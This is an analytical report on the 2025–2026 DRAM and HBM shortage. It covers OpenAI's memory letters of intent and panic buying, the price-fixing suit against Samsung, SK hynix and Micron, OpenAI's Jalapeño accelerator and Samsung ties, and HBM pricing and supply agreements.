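The Deep Dive argues that PC makers ordered memory early, and ordered more than they needed, because they expected OpenAI to take a large part of future supply. In its account, these orders emptied the producers' stocks, so the next customers faced longer waits and ordered more as well. Buying of this kind raises prices even if OpenAI never places an order.

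The price increases began before the letters. Contract prices had been rising since the second quarter of 2025. Micron raised its prices by 30% in September, according to Burch. On 19 September, TrendForce's *4Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) attributed the expected fourth-quarter increase to early purchases of server memory by US cloud companies.

But hardly anyone expected prices to rise so sharply. On 10 September, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) still predicted small price declines for the first half of 2026, but prices roughly tripled in those six months. The best evidence for panic buying is that the fourth-quarter forecast more than quadrupled between late September and late November, the period in which OpenAI signed its letters.

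In the same weeks, cloud and AI companies were settling their data center budgets for 2026, which Burch considers the start of the price increases. When TrendForce raised its forecast in October, it cited larger orders from cloud companies, and in its review of the quarter it again credited "aggressive additional orders". Those orders could have been partly a reaction to OpenAI's announcement. Some were probably for OpenAI's own use, since partners such as Oracle buy servers on which OpenAI runs its models. Order volumes alone are therefore not enough to separate OpenAI's influence from that of the cloud companies.

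Events in 2026 make the letters a poor explanation for why the shortage lasted. In March, Oracle and OpenAI abandoned a plan to expand their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. The Deep Dive took this as a sign that the demand behind the letters was unravelling, and cited an analyst who expected memory prices to ease if OpenAI cut its investment. But DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the following quarter, mostly because of higher prices. A panic can continue after its cause has gone, but in this case cloud companies also kept buying at the higher prices.

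US cloud companies may have bought more memory than they needed at the time. DRAMeXchange reported in July 2026 that their memory inventories grew in the second quarter because they lacked the CPUs to finish their servers. They kept ordering, a form of stockpiling, because they expected another shortage in 2027.

Burch suggests a more deliberate strategy, in which OpenAI buys more memory than it needs so that people cannot run AI models cheaply on their own devices. Burch, too, calculates that 900,000 wafers a month is far more than a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need. But the surplus exists only if OpenAI buys the wafers, which Burch assumes by treating the letters as purchase contracts. Burch presents the motive as hypothetical and offers no evidence from inside OpenAI.

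### Cloud orders, low investment and HBM

The usual alternative explanation for the shortage is spending by the large cloud companies. They were certainly buying more equipment, but the growth in their budgets greatly overstates the increase, because part of that growth is a result of the shortage. TrendForce estimated in August 2026 that their capital spending would grow 98% that year. If spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026. Memory would account for 47% of that, or 93, leaving 105 for everything else, only slightly more than the entire 2025 budget.

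The timing of their orders is better evidence. TrendForce linked cloud purchases to rising prices before the letters, in the quarter of the letters and in every quarter after that. In the third quarter of 2026, almost a year after OpenAI's announcement, North American cloud companies finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements and then ordered RDIMMs on top of them, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

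Memory makers invested little after the slump of 2023, so supply could not catch up with demand. This left the market vulnerable to any sudden increase in orders, whoever placed them. Low investment doesn't explain why prices jumped in late 2025 rather than a year earlier, because there were already too few factories in late 2024.

The move to HBM also began before October 2025. In its July and September forecasts, TrendForce said producers were shifting capacity from memory for PCs and phones to more advanced products. But HBM became a weaker explanation as the shortage went on. In October, TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable during 2026 than HBM3e, the HBM generation then in wide use, yet DDR5 prices rose faster than before.

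The letters therefore probably added to a price rise that cloud orders had already started, and may have done so mainly in October and November 2025. Estimating how much they added would require individual customers' order records, which producers keep private.

### The charge that producers hold back supply

Memory producers benefit from high prices, so many buyers suspect them of keeping supply short. TrendForce's reports describe some deliberate restraint. In September 2025 it summarized the producers' strategy as "profit over volume". Its *DRAM Industry Analysis-4Q25* described suppliers as "holding back inventory", although it also put their stocks at a two-year low, so they had little to hold back. In July 2026 TrendForce reported "disciplined production cuts" in consumer DRAM by the leading manufacturers.

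A large producer can have reason to limit production even without an agreement with its rivals. If 1% more memory on the market lowers the price by 3%, a company with 38% of the market, roughly Samsung's share, that makes 10% more chips adds 3.8% to world supply and lowers the price by 11.4%. Its revenue falls by about 2.5%, and it also has to pay for the extra production. Under the same assumption, a company with 21%, like Micron, would gain about 3% in revenue, which might not cover the added costs, while one with 1% would gain almost 10%.

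Small Taiwanese producers added DDR4 capacity, but too little to replace what the large producers had withdrawn. One of them, PSMC, licensed a manufacturing process from Micron and was expected to increase its output considerably. The license is evidence that Micron was not trying to keep all DRAM scarce, but it is weak evidence because PSMC is so small.

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to act alike instead of deciding independently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids such agreements, but US antitrust law allows competitors to make similar decisions independently, even when each is watching the others. The plaintiffs want to represent others who bought the companies' memory indirectly, for example inside a computer.

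The plaintiffs say the producers cut output from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM and ended mainstream DDR4 production within a few months of one another in 2025. They say prices then rose 697% in 18 months. TrendForce's contract figures suggest a smaller rise, although spot prices rose faster than contract prices in late 2025. The plaintiffs also say Micron closed Crucial "at the most profitable price point in its history" (complaint quoted in MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026).

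The producers asked the court to dismiss the case. They attributed the shortage to booming AI demand and said they had left DDR4 at different times and feared Chinese competition. They also pointed to a similar lawsuit over supply cuts between 2016 and 2018, which the same three companies had defeated on appeal in 2022.

Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the DRAM price-fixing lawsuit on 14 November 2026. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make an agreement to fix prices plausible. The ruling "does not mean that the defendants are guilty", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

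LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that Wise accepted some of the plaintiffs' arguments and rejected others. Wise did not find the move to HBM suspicious in itself, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. Wise also set aside the claims about DDR3, which Micron had continued to make, and gave no weight to the companies' meetings at industry conferences.

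But based on the facts alleged, Wise thought the companies were unlikely to have taken several other steps independently. All three signed long-term HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM. Micron closed Crucial, Samsung and Micron delayed or stopped new plants, and none of the three expanded conventional DRAM production much despite record prices.

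These steps are weaker evidence than they first appear. Micron had its own reason to close Crucial, because it could earn more by selling the brand's chips to data centers. After the 2023 downturn, a producer may also hesitate to build a factory that won't open for several years. By mid-2026, producers were signing long-term agreements for conventional server memory too, despite their earlier refusals.

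The customer questionnaires are harder to explain. In January 2026, all three companies allegedly began asking buyers almost identical questions about how they would use the memory they ordered. Wise wrote that this would "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy", and noted that the AI boom had started years before the questions did. But the severe shortage was only a few months old, and a producer rationing chips has good reason to check for hoarding and duplicate orders. That does not explain why the companies' wording would be so similar, though the plaintiffs have not yet shown how the companies could have shared it.

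Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement among the producers, demand would remain an explanation for the price surge. The producers first cut output during a slump, when they were losing billions, and prices did not surge until more than two years later. The questionnaires came after the large increase of late 2025. An agreement could still have worsened the shortage by keeping the producers from expanding once orders grew.

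The industry's history adds to the suspicion. The US Justice Department began investigating a DRAM cartel in 2002, and several companies and twelve individuals pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million in fines. Micron cooperated in exchange for amnesty, according to the State of Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). TechSpot wrongly reports that Micron pleaded guilty along with Samsung and SK hynix.

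The court gave the three producers until 7 December 2026 to answer the new complaint and scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027.

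## June to September 2026: OpenAI and Samsung extend their dealings to processors and software

While memory prices were climbing, OpenAI sold its software to Samsung and prepared an AI processor that would need its own supply of HBM. In September, the head of OpenAI's Korean business spoke of producing chips jointly with Samsung. Several reporters took this to mean that Samsung's foundry would make OpenAI's processors, though OpenAI had not said so.

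### The trip that Altman postponed

Altman was due in Korea on Sunday 14 June 2026 for a two-day visit, his first since OpenAI signed the letters of intent. He planned to lecture at Samsung's offices in Suwon and to meet executives of the internet companies Naver and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to visit Korea for talks* (2026). Herald Business reported that the lecture was for staff of Device eXperience (DX), the Samsung division that makes phones, televisions and appliances. Farooqui (2026), on the Samsung news site SamMobile, also listed meetings with TM Roh, who runs DX, and Jun Young-hyun, who runs the chip division.

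On 12 June, OpenAI postponed the visit and the rest of Altman's Asian tour because of "unavoidable personal circumstances". Sources later told the Yonhap news agency that the reason was the birth of his second daughter, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman postpones visit to Korea due to daughter's birth* (2026).

A quarrel with Samsung is an unlikely explanation for the cancellation, because Altman called off his whole Asian tour, not just the Samsung visit, and within days the two companies announced a large software agreement. Farooqui wondered whether a stalled chip project had contributed. In May, Farooqui (2026) had passed on a Korean report that Samsung was designing an Arm-based processor for OpenAI and that work had slowed because of strategic differences. Altman did go to the G7 summit in France on 17 June, so he was able to travel that week.

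OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, still came to Korea for a developer event on 15 June. Chen and a colleague held no separate meetings with Samsung, according to DigitalToday.

### Samsung becomes a ChatGPT customer

Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after some of its code leaked through ChatGPT, according to TechBriefly (2026). Three years later, Samsung agreed to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide. OpenAI called this one of its largest business deployments in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), but did not say how many people it covered. Samsung planned to use the tools in software development, marketing, product development and manufacturing.

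OpenAI said the number of people in Korea using Codex each week had risen by nearly 800% since 1 February. By the end of August, Korean companies and institutions had about 28 times as many ChatGPT Enterprise users as a year before, according to KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. OpenAI declined to give absolute numbers, so the growth may have started from a small base.

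The agreement made Samsung a customer of OpenAI as well as a prospective supplier. Samsung also allowed DX employees to use Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### OpenAI's own accelerator

On 24 June, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator. It is for running finished models (inference), not for training them. OpenAI designed the architecture around the needs of language models. Broadcom helped turn the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking technology, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks, according to OpenAI (2026). The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the processor.

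Each Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Rubin has 288 gigabytes and 22 terabytes per second. With Llama 3.1 70B, Jalapeño's lower bandwidth would limit a single user to about 110 tokens per second, compared with 157 on Rubin.

But Jalapeño is rated at only 700 watts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put Rubin at 1,800 watts or more. Jalapeño can therefore read 22 terabytes per second per kilowatt, and Rubin at most about 12. Shan, Xie and Nanos argue that speed per kilowatt matters more to OpenAI than speed per chip, because electricity limits how much its data centers can do.

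*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, reported OpenAI's first measurements. On three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. Shan and colleagues watched test runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the figures. They considered Rubin the fairer comparison, since it also uses HBM4. Jalapeño still produced more per megawatt than Rubin did in the results available in July, but about the same per dollar.

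OpenAI and Broadcom have to find the HBM for the Jalapeño chip themselves. Nvidia arranges the HBM for the accelerators it sells, so a customer who buys a Rubin system gets the memory with it.

*Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (Yang, 2026) cites a March report in the Korea Economic Daily that Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 for the chip in the second half of 2026. That is 100 million gigabytes, enough for about 460,000 Jalapeños. At roughly one terabyte of HBM per wafer, it would take 100,000 wafers, or about 17,000 a month. OpenAI's projected demand in the letters of intent was more than fifty times that monthly rate.

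Samsung declined to comment on the report. Shan and colleagues also thought Samsung was the likely supplier, but the reported 800 million gigabits does not fit OpenAI's later schedule. In August, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expected most of the production to happen late in 2027. Memory has to arrive before the accelerators can be assembled, but few buyers would want to store it for a year. The reported quantity may have been a ceiling that Samsung never expected to reach in 2026, or the deliveries may have been delayed.

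Even a smaller order would probably be worth far more than Samsung's ChatGPT subscriptions. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, the full 100 million gigabytes would cost $1.5 billion. Assuming Samsung paid $30 a month for each of 200,000 employees, OpenAI would receive $72 million a year.

### The San Francisco summit

South Korean President Lee Jae-myung hosted an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July. Altman attended, along with the heads of Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic, Samsung and SK Group. *South Korean memory giants Samsung and SK Hynix are set to announce* (Uko, 2026) had relayed a report that the two memory makers would announce very large deals with leading US technology companies. They did announce such deals, but OpenAI was not among the buyers named.

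Korean officials put the chip partnerships at $950 billion over five years (Yi, 2026, *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*; The Korea Herald, *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had signed supply deals with Samsung and SK hynix (Cherney and Yang, 2026).

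| Companies | Stated value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | Over $500 billion | HBM and AI data centers |
| SK Group and other technology companies | Up to about $250 billion | Memory |
| Samsung and Broadcom | $200 billion | Memory, foundry work and packaging |
| Anthropic with Samsung and SK hynix | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI with Samsung or SK hynix | No new supply deal announced | – |

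It is unclear how firm these agreements were. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, called them "advance orders for memory chips" and said the customers had committed to buy. But Samsung and Broadcom had signed a memorandum of understanding, and The Korea Herald reported that SK had agreed to "pursue" supply partnerships. The SK–Nvidia figure also includes data centers, so not all of the $950 billion is for chips.

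Han (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman met SK chairman Chey Tae-won in San Francisco to discuss HBM and DRAM, and was due to meet Samsung's Jay Y. Lee the next day to discuss memory, foundry work and Samsung's use of AI. Chey told the summit that OpenAI had urged SK to supply it directly.

A direct contract would let OpenAI decide how to allocate the memory it buys. If Nvidia or Broadcom buys the HBM, the buyer can decide which customers get the finished accelerators first. Samsung's agreement with Broadcom could cover memory for Jalapeño, but Broadcom also develops accelerators with Google, and the companies did not say how they would divide the $200 billion.

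### What OpenAI said in September

On 9 September, Harrison Kim, the general manager of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference in Seoul that one of the areas where OpenAI had made the most progress with Samsung was "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Kim did not elaborate. Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers.

Shaik (2026), in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, treated the remark as confirmation of a foundry order, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained Samsung's role. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) relayed a Korean outlet's warning that it was too early to assume an order, since nobody had disclosed a manufacturer, a process or a volume.

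The next day, OpenAI Korea said Kim had been referring to the existing relationship, including Samsung's adoption of ChatGPT and the 2025 letter of intent. "We have nothing new to announce on this front," the company added, according to KSL.

Kim was most likely referring to memory. Samsung's HBM4 was reportedly going into OpenAI's chip, the letter of intent was about memory, and Kim also spoke at the press conference about growing demand for memory. The two companies could have been producing HBM4 for the first Jalapeño and researching memory for its successors.

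Kim may have meant the Arm-based processor that had reportedly stalled in May. Wccftech's *OpenAI’s “Sweetpea” Earbuds To Use Samsung’s 2nm Exynos Chip* also described a rumor that Samsung would make a small processor for OpenAI earbuds. Neither chip would be a data center accelerator. OpenAI said in August that its second accelerator was "deep in development" and a third was taking shape, but an earlier report, cited in TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026*, said the second would use TSMC's A16 process. If that plan still holds, a Samsung-made accelerator would have to be an additional version or a later generation.

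### Why two foundries would suggest large volumes

Tom's Hardware inferred that OpenAI would need very large numbers of chips if it used both TSMC and Samsung. The reasoning is sound if both foundries make the same chip. Each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, so engineers have to redo much of the physical layout, test it again and pay for another set of masks, the patterned plates used to print a chip.

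Suppose the second version costs $300 million. That adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip if the company orders 100,000, but only $100 if it orders three million. A company that needs relatively few chips would normally stay with one foundry.

The argument is weaker if Samsung makes a different product, such as a later accelerator or a chip for earbuds, because OpenAI would have to pay for a new design anyway. A customer may also turn to a second foundry, even for a fairly small order, because the first has no spare capacity.

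### What Samsung could gain OpenAI as a single supplier

Samsung has memory, foundry and packaging businesses, so it could in principle produce the whole accelerator. Jalapeño needs at least two companies, because TSMC makes the processor and packages it with another company's HBM.

One possible advantage lies in the base die, the chip at the bottom of an HBM stack that passes data between the memory layers and the accelerator. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry, while SK hynix uses TSMC. Engineers could move some of the accelerator's memory circuits into the base die, freeing space on the accelerator for calculation. That would help a chip like Jalapeño, whose main die, according to Shan and colleagues, is already about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. The memory and processor teams would have to agree early on how to divide the work, which is easier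 inside one company.

Samsung could also package the processor and memory together itself instead of sending its HBM to TSMC, so OpenAI would not have to wait for space on TSMC's packaging lines. Because Samsung would make both parts, suppliers could not dispute which of them was at fault if a finished accelerator failed.

OpenAI could also use processor orders to bargain for memory. *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Samsung's two logic-chip businesses were losing money in September, so a large foundry customer might get better treatment when Samsung allocates scarce HBM. But OpenAI would then depend on Samsung for both processors and memory, and a problem at Samsung could halt production of the entire accelerator.

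### Samsung's limited 2-nanometer capacity

Samsung's most advanced production process is called 2-nanometer, which refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip. Hsiao reported that the foundry was running out of capacity. A full foundry can still lose money if too many chips are faulty or if prices do not cover the cost of its factories. If its foundry is nearly full, Samsung has less reason to offer OpenAI extra memory in exchange for an order.

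A factory with a low yield, or share of chips that work, gets fewer usable chips from the same capacity. Park (2026) described a move to Samsung as a bet on resilience over reliability because Samsung's yields trail TSMC's. If 55% of the chips on a Samsung wafer worked and 80% of those on a TSMC wafer did, Samsung would need about 45% more wafers to deliver the same number of working chips.

Other customers want the same production lines. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung's foundry in July 2025. Broadcom's memorandum includes foundry work, which could lead Samsung to make chips for OpenAI or its competitors. TrendForce reported in September that Anthropic was exploring the 2-nanometer process and Samsung's packaging for a chip of its own, but had not yet begun detailed design.

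## Late October 2026: how much memory was left to buy, and what OpenAI could pay

Foundry space was scarce at Samsung in the autumn of 2026, and HBM was even scarcer. SK hynix reported its third-quarter results on 28 October, and Samsung reported on 29 October, two days before the Yongin meeting. Both companies had made record profits and told analysts that they could not deliver as much memory as customers wanted.

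### Record profits at both producers

Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80.4 billion) in the third quarter, nearly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of that, so the rest of the company, including phones, added less than 1 trillion.

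SK hynix (2026) announced a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) gives the profit as $62.4 billion. The profit was almost eleven times the company's loss for all of 2023. Brokerages had expected about 77 trillion won, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026).

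| | Samsung | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, Q3 2026 | 107.4 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won |
| Operating margin on chips | 72% | 80% |
| HBM for 2027 | Sold out | Volumes and prices settled |
| Long-term agreements | 10 signed, 10 under negotiation | 14 signed |
| Capacity under those agreements | Target of 60–70% for 2030 | Over 50% for 2027 and 2028 |
| Shortage expected to last | Through 2028 | Until 2030 |

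These profits weakened a common bargaining tool of large customers, the offer to help pay for a new factory. SK hynix could pay for a good deal of construction itself. It ended September with 114.5 trillion won in cash and only 15.8 trillion in debt, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

### What "sold out" meant

Samsung had agreed on its target prices for all the HBM it planned to supply in 2027, and major customers were still asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK hynix had also finished negotiating its HBM volumes and prices for 2027, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. A customer that still needed HBM for 2027 could get it only if another customer gave up an allocation or the factories produced more than planned. Higher output was possible, because SK hynix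 had just raised its HBM4 yield target after exceeding the original one.

SK hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that included volumes still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. Management thought the volumes under negotiation were very likely to become orders because customers had specific purchase plans (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

SK hynix's signed agreements covered a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company planned to keep roughly that proportion in the longer term and adjust its use of the rest as the market changed, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "sold out". A newcomer could probably still compete for some of the remaining capacity, but in 2027 only for ordinary DRAM, not HBM.

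Jie reports that Kim Ki-tae, who runs HBM sales at SK hynix, told analysts that customers were asking for more than double what the company could deliver. Customers can request more than they need, however. One that needs 100 units might ask each of the three producers for 60, expecting each to deliver less, and its requests would then total 180.

But accelerator makers were also planning to put less HBM in each product, which reduces performance. In September, TrendForce expected them to consider stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve, according to 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. With eight layers of the same chips, a Rubin accelerator would have 192 gigabytes instead of 288, so the memory used in two accelerators would be enough for three. An accelerator running Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up 140 gigabytes, would then have room for one conversation of 100,000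 tokens instead of four.

Eight-layer stacks also cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, because each one still needs its own base die. SK hynix expects the larger memory chips in HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, to make up for much of the lost capacity. Few customers would accept these drawbacks if they could buy more twelve-layer stacks, so at least part of the excess demand was real.

### Why the average HBM price was due to double

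On 29 September, TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM would rise 121%, from $1.74 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. In November, TrendForce lowered both prices slightly, to $1.67 and $3.70, which made the rise 122%, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

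A producer's average price can rise even if no product becomes more expensive, because customers may switch to costlier products. For example, a hypothetical producer that sells seven units of old memory at $1 and three units of new memory at $2 has an average price of $1.30. If it sells five of each the next year at the same prices, the average rises 15% to $1.50. If both prices also double, the average rises 131% to $3, although the price of each product has risen only 100%.

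Jie attributes the 121% increase to tight supply and a larger share of HBM4 "rather than uniform price increases". The larger share of HBM4 seems to explain much less of the increase than tight supply does. TrendForce's November figures put HBM4 at 31% of HBM shipments in 2026, at a price of at least $2.05 per gigabit, and at 51% of shipments in 2027. If HBM4 averaged $2.05 in 2026, all other HBM must have averaged about $1.50. If neither price changed, the 2027 mix would raise the overall average from $1.67 to $1.78, or about 7%. If HBM4 instead averaged $2.50 in 2026, the change in mix would raise the overall average by about 14%.

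Most of the rise must therefore come from higher prices within each generation. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the same range. HBM4E, at over $5 per gigabit, will raise the average slightly more once production grows in the second half of the year.

HBM prices had lagged behind the rise in ordinary DRAM prices. Buyers agree on HBM prices well in advance, so many of the 2026 prices were set before the steepest increases in ordinary DRAM. The two products are made in the same factories, and Sohn In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, argues that HBM has to keep pace with what ordinary DRAM earns. If DDR5 sells for $1.20 per gigabit and a wafer holds three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM, then HBM needs to sell for $3.60 per gigabit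 to bring in as much per wafer, and more than that to cover the cost of stacking.

According to Sohn, Samsung was negotiating HBM4 prices between about $4 and the high $4 range in early October. SK hynix had reportedly reopened talks with some customers and raised the price of some of its HBM4 to just over $3. 권 cautions that neither company had confirmed these prices. If the report about SK hynix is right, customers that had discussed a price early could not count on getting it.

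### How the long-term agreements worked

SK hynix's long-term supply agreements usually run for five years, and some customers wanted to extend theirs. The price follows the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits, which give them a reason to place the orders they planned.

In a hypothetical agreement with a range of $2 to $4 per gigabit, the customer pays the market price within that range. The customer still pays $4 if the market price reaches $5, but pays $2 if it falls to $1, twice as much as a competitor who waited. Prices could drop within the term of an agreement signed in 2026. Kang Kyung-soo of Counterpoint thinks DRAM and NAND prices could fall by 20–30% in 2028, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*.

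Customers without an agreement run a different risk, because the whole shortage falls on them. For example, if producers can supply 100 units, customers want 120 and long-term agreements cover 50, the customers with agreements receive everything they ordered. The others want 70 units and get 50, a shortfall of 29%, compared with 17% if all customers shared the shortage equally. In July, industry sources were already citing the growing share of DRAM capacity under long-term agreements as a reason for higher HBM prices (Han, 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027 as AI demand*).

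SK hynix's 14 signatories included large cloud companies. Samsung was also signing customers outside the data center business, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment. The three producers had 50 agreements in total, 26 of them Micron's, but probably with far fewer than 50 customers, since large buyers have good reason to sign with more than one producer.

Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic had all announced partnerships with Korean memory makers in July, some firmer than others. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, had signed a memorandum with Samsung in March that covered HBM4 for its next accelerator. Samsung's foundry may also start making AMD products in 2028, according to Sohn. Samsung would then both supply AMD's memory and manufacture its chips, an arrangement OpenAI might also want. OpenAI's only announced memory agreements with the two Korean companies were still the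 letters of intent from October 2025.

### OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT Pro tier because demand for its Astra model had outgrown its capacity. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company was "pulling all the levers possible to sustain the demand", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more*, which cites Fortune. Turning away the customers who pay most is a strong sign of a shortage, but OpenAI could equally have been short of accelerators, buildings or electricity as of memory. Microsoft also had more demand than it could serve in October and was waiting for other companies to deliver delayed data center capacity.

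OpenAI planned to use far more equipment than it had. In October 2025, Altman put its commitments at about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of roughly $1.4 trillion over several years. In February 2026, the company, which had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, gave investors a target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The same month, Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI, with conditions on part of the money. Samsung and SK hynix together made more than $110 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

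One gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, at 200 kilowatts per rack, would contain about 830 million gigabits of HBM. At TrendForce's 2027 prices for HBM4, that would cost between $2.5 billion and $4.6 billion, compared with $1.7 billion at the lowest 2026 price. The HBM for 30 gigawatts would cost $75–137 billion. These figures exclude storage, the DRAM attached to the CPUs, and whatever margin Nvidia adds when it resells the HBM inside an accelerator.

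OpenAI would not need to pay all of this at once, and it could pay some of it from the income of the new data centers. But its 2025 revenue would have covered the HBM for only three to five gigawatts at 2027 prices, so it depended on investors or lenders for a large expansion. Jie describes raising that money as Altman's other main problem in Korea, at a time when investors wanted clearer returns from AI spending.

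### Who buys the memory that OpenAI uses

Much of the memory behind ChatGPT reaches OpenAI inside equipment that other companies buy or build. When Oracle or Microsoft installs Nvidia systems and rents them to OpenAI, Nvidia has already bought the HBM. The cloud company or its server supplier buys the solid-state drives and the memory modules for other servers. OpenAI pays for all of this through its rental bill, often months or years later.

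OpenAI's own accelerator is the main exception. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of systems with Nvidia, 6 with AMD and 10 with Broadcom. Only the Broadcom systems use OpenAI's design, and they would make up 38% of the capacity if all three plans went ahead in full. In 2026 their share was probably close to zero, since OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeños that year. SK chairman Chey Tae-won said in July that OpenAI had urged SK to supply it directly, which also suggests that OpenAI was buying little from SK at the time.

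Indirect buying protects OpenAI to some extent, because Nvidia has far more influence over memory makers than OpenAI does. It also means OpenAI competes with Nvidia's other customers for finished systems. More HBM for Jalapeño would reduce OpenAI's dependence on indirect buying, but in a sold-out year some of it could come from supply that would otherwise go to Nvidia or AMD, which also provide OpenAI with accelerators.

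### Could OpenAI outbid Microsoft, Google or Nvidia?

According to Sean, TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%, up from 22% in 2026. That leaves 27% for all other buyers, including AMD, Amazon and the partners building Jalapeño. Nvidia also increased its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly through multi-year memory purchases.

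OpenAI could probably match these companies on price for a limited quantity. A Jalapeño holds 1,728 gigabits of HBM4, worth about $3,500 at the lowest 2026 price and up to $9,500 in 2027. Spread over four years of continuous use, the extra $6,000 comes to 17 cents an hour, while customers commonly pay several dollars an hour to rent a leading accelerator. A company turning away subscribers because it lacks computing capacity would lose more by leaving accelerators unbuilt than by paying the higher price.

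Deposits and five-year purchase obligations are harder for OpenAI to match. A producer has to judge whether the customer will still be able to pay in 2031, even if prices fall. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in its latest quarter, about three quarters of it (about $34 billion) on GPUs, CPUs and other short-lived equipment. That $34 billion is more than twice OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. Google and Nvidia can also fund such commitments from their established businesses, while OpenAI first has to persuade its backers to fund them.

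The cloud companies were nevertheless approaching their own limits. The largest technology companies were putting over 80% of the cash from their operations into capital spending, up from less than half in the past, and Microsoft was putting in 96%, according to Kang's figures in 황. Kang expected their investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and possibly stop growing in 2028. SK hynix was more optimistic, expecting cloud companies to increase capital spending by more than 60% in 2027. It told analysts that the electricity capacity those companies had secured would more than double.

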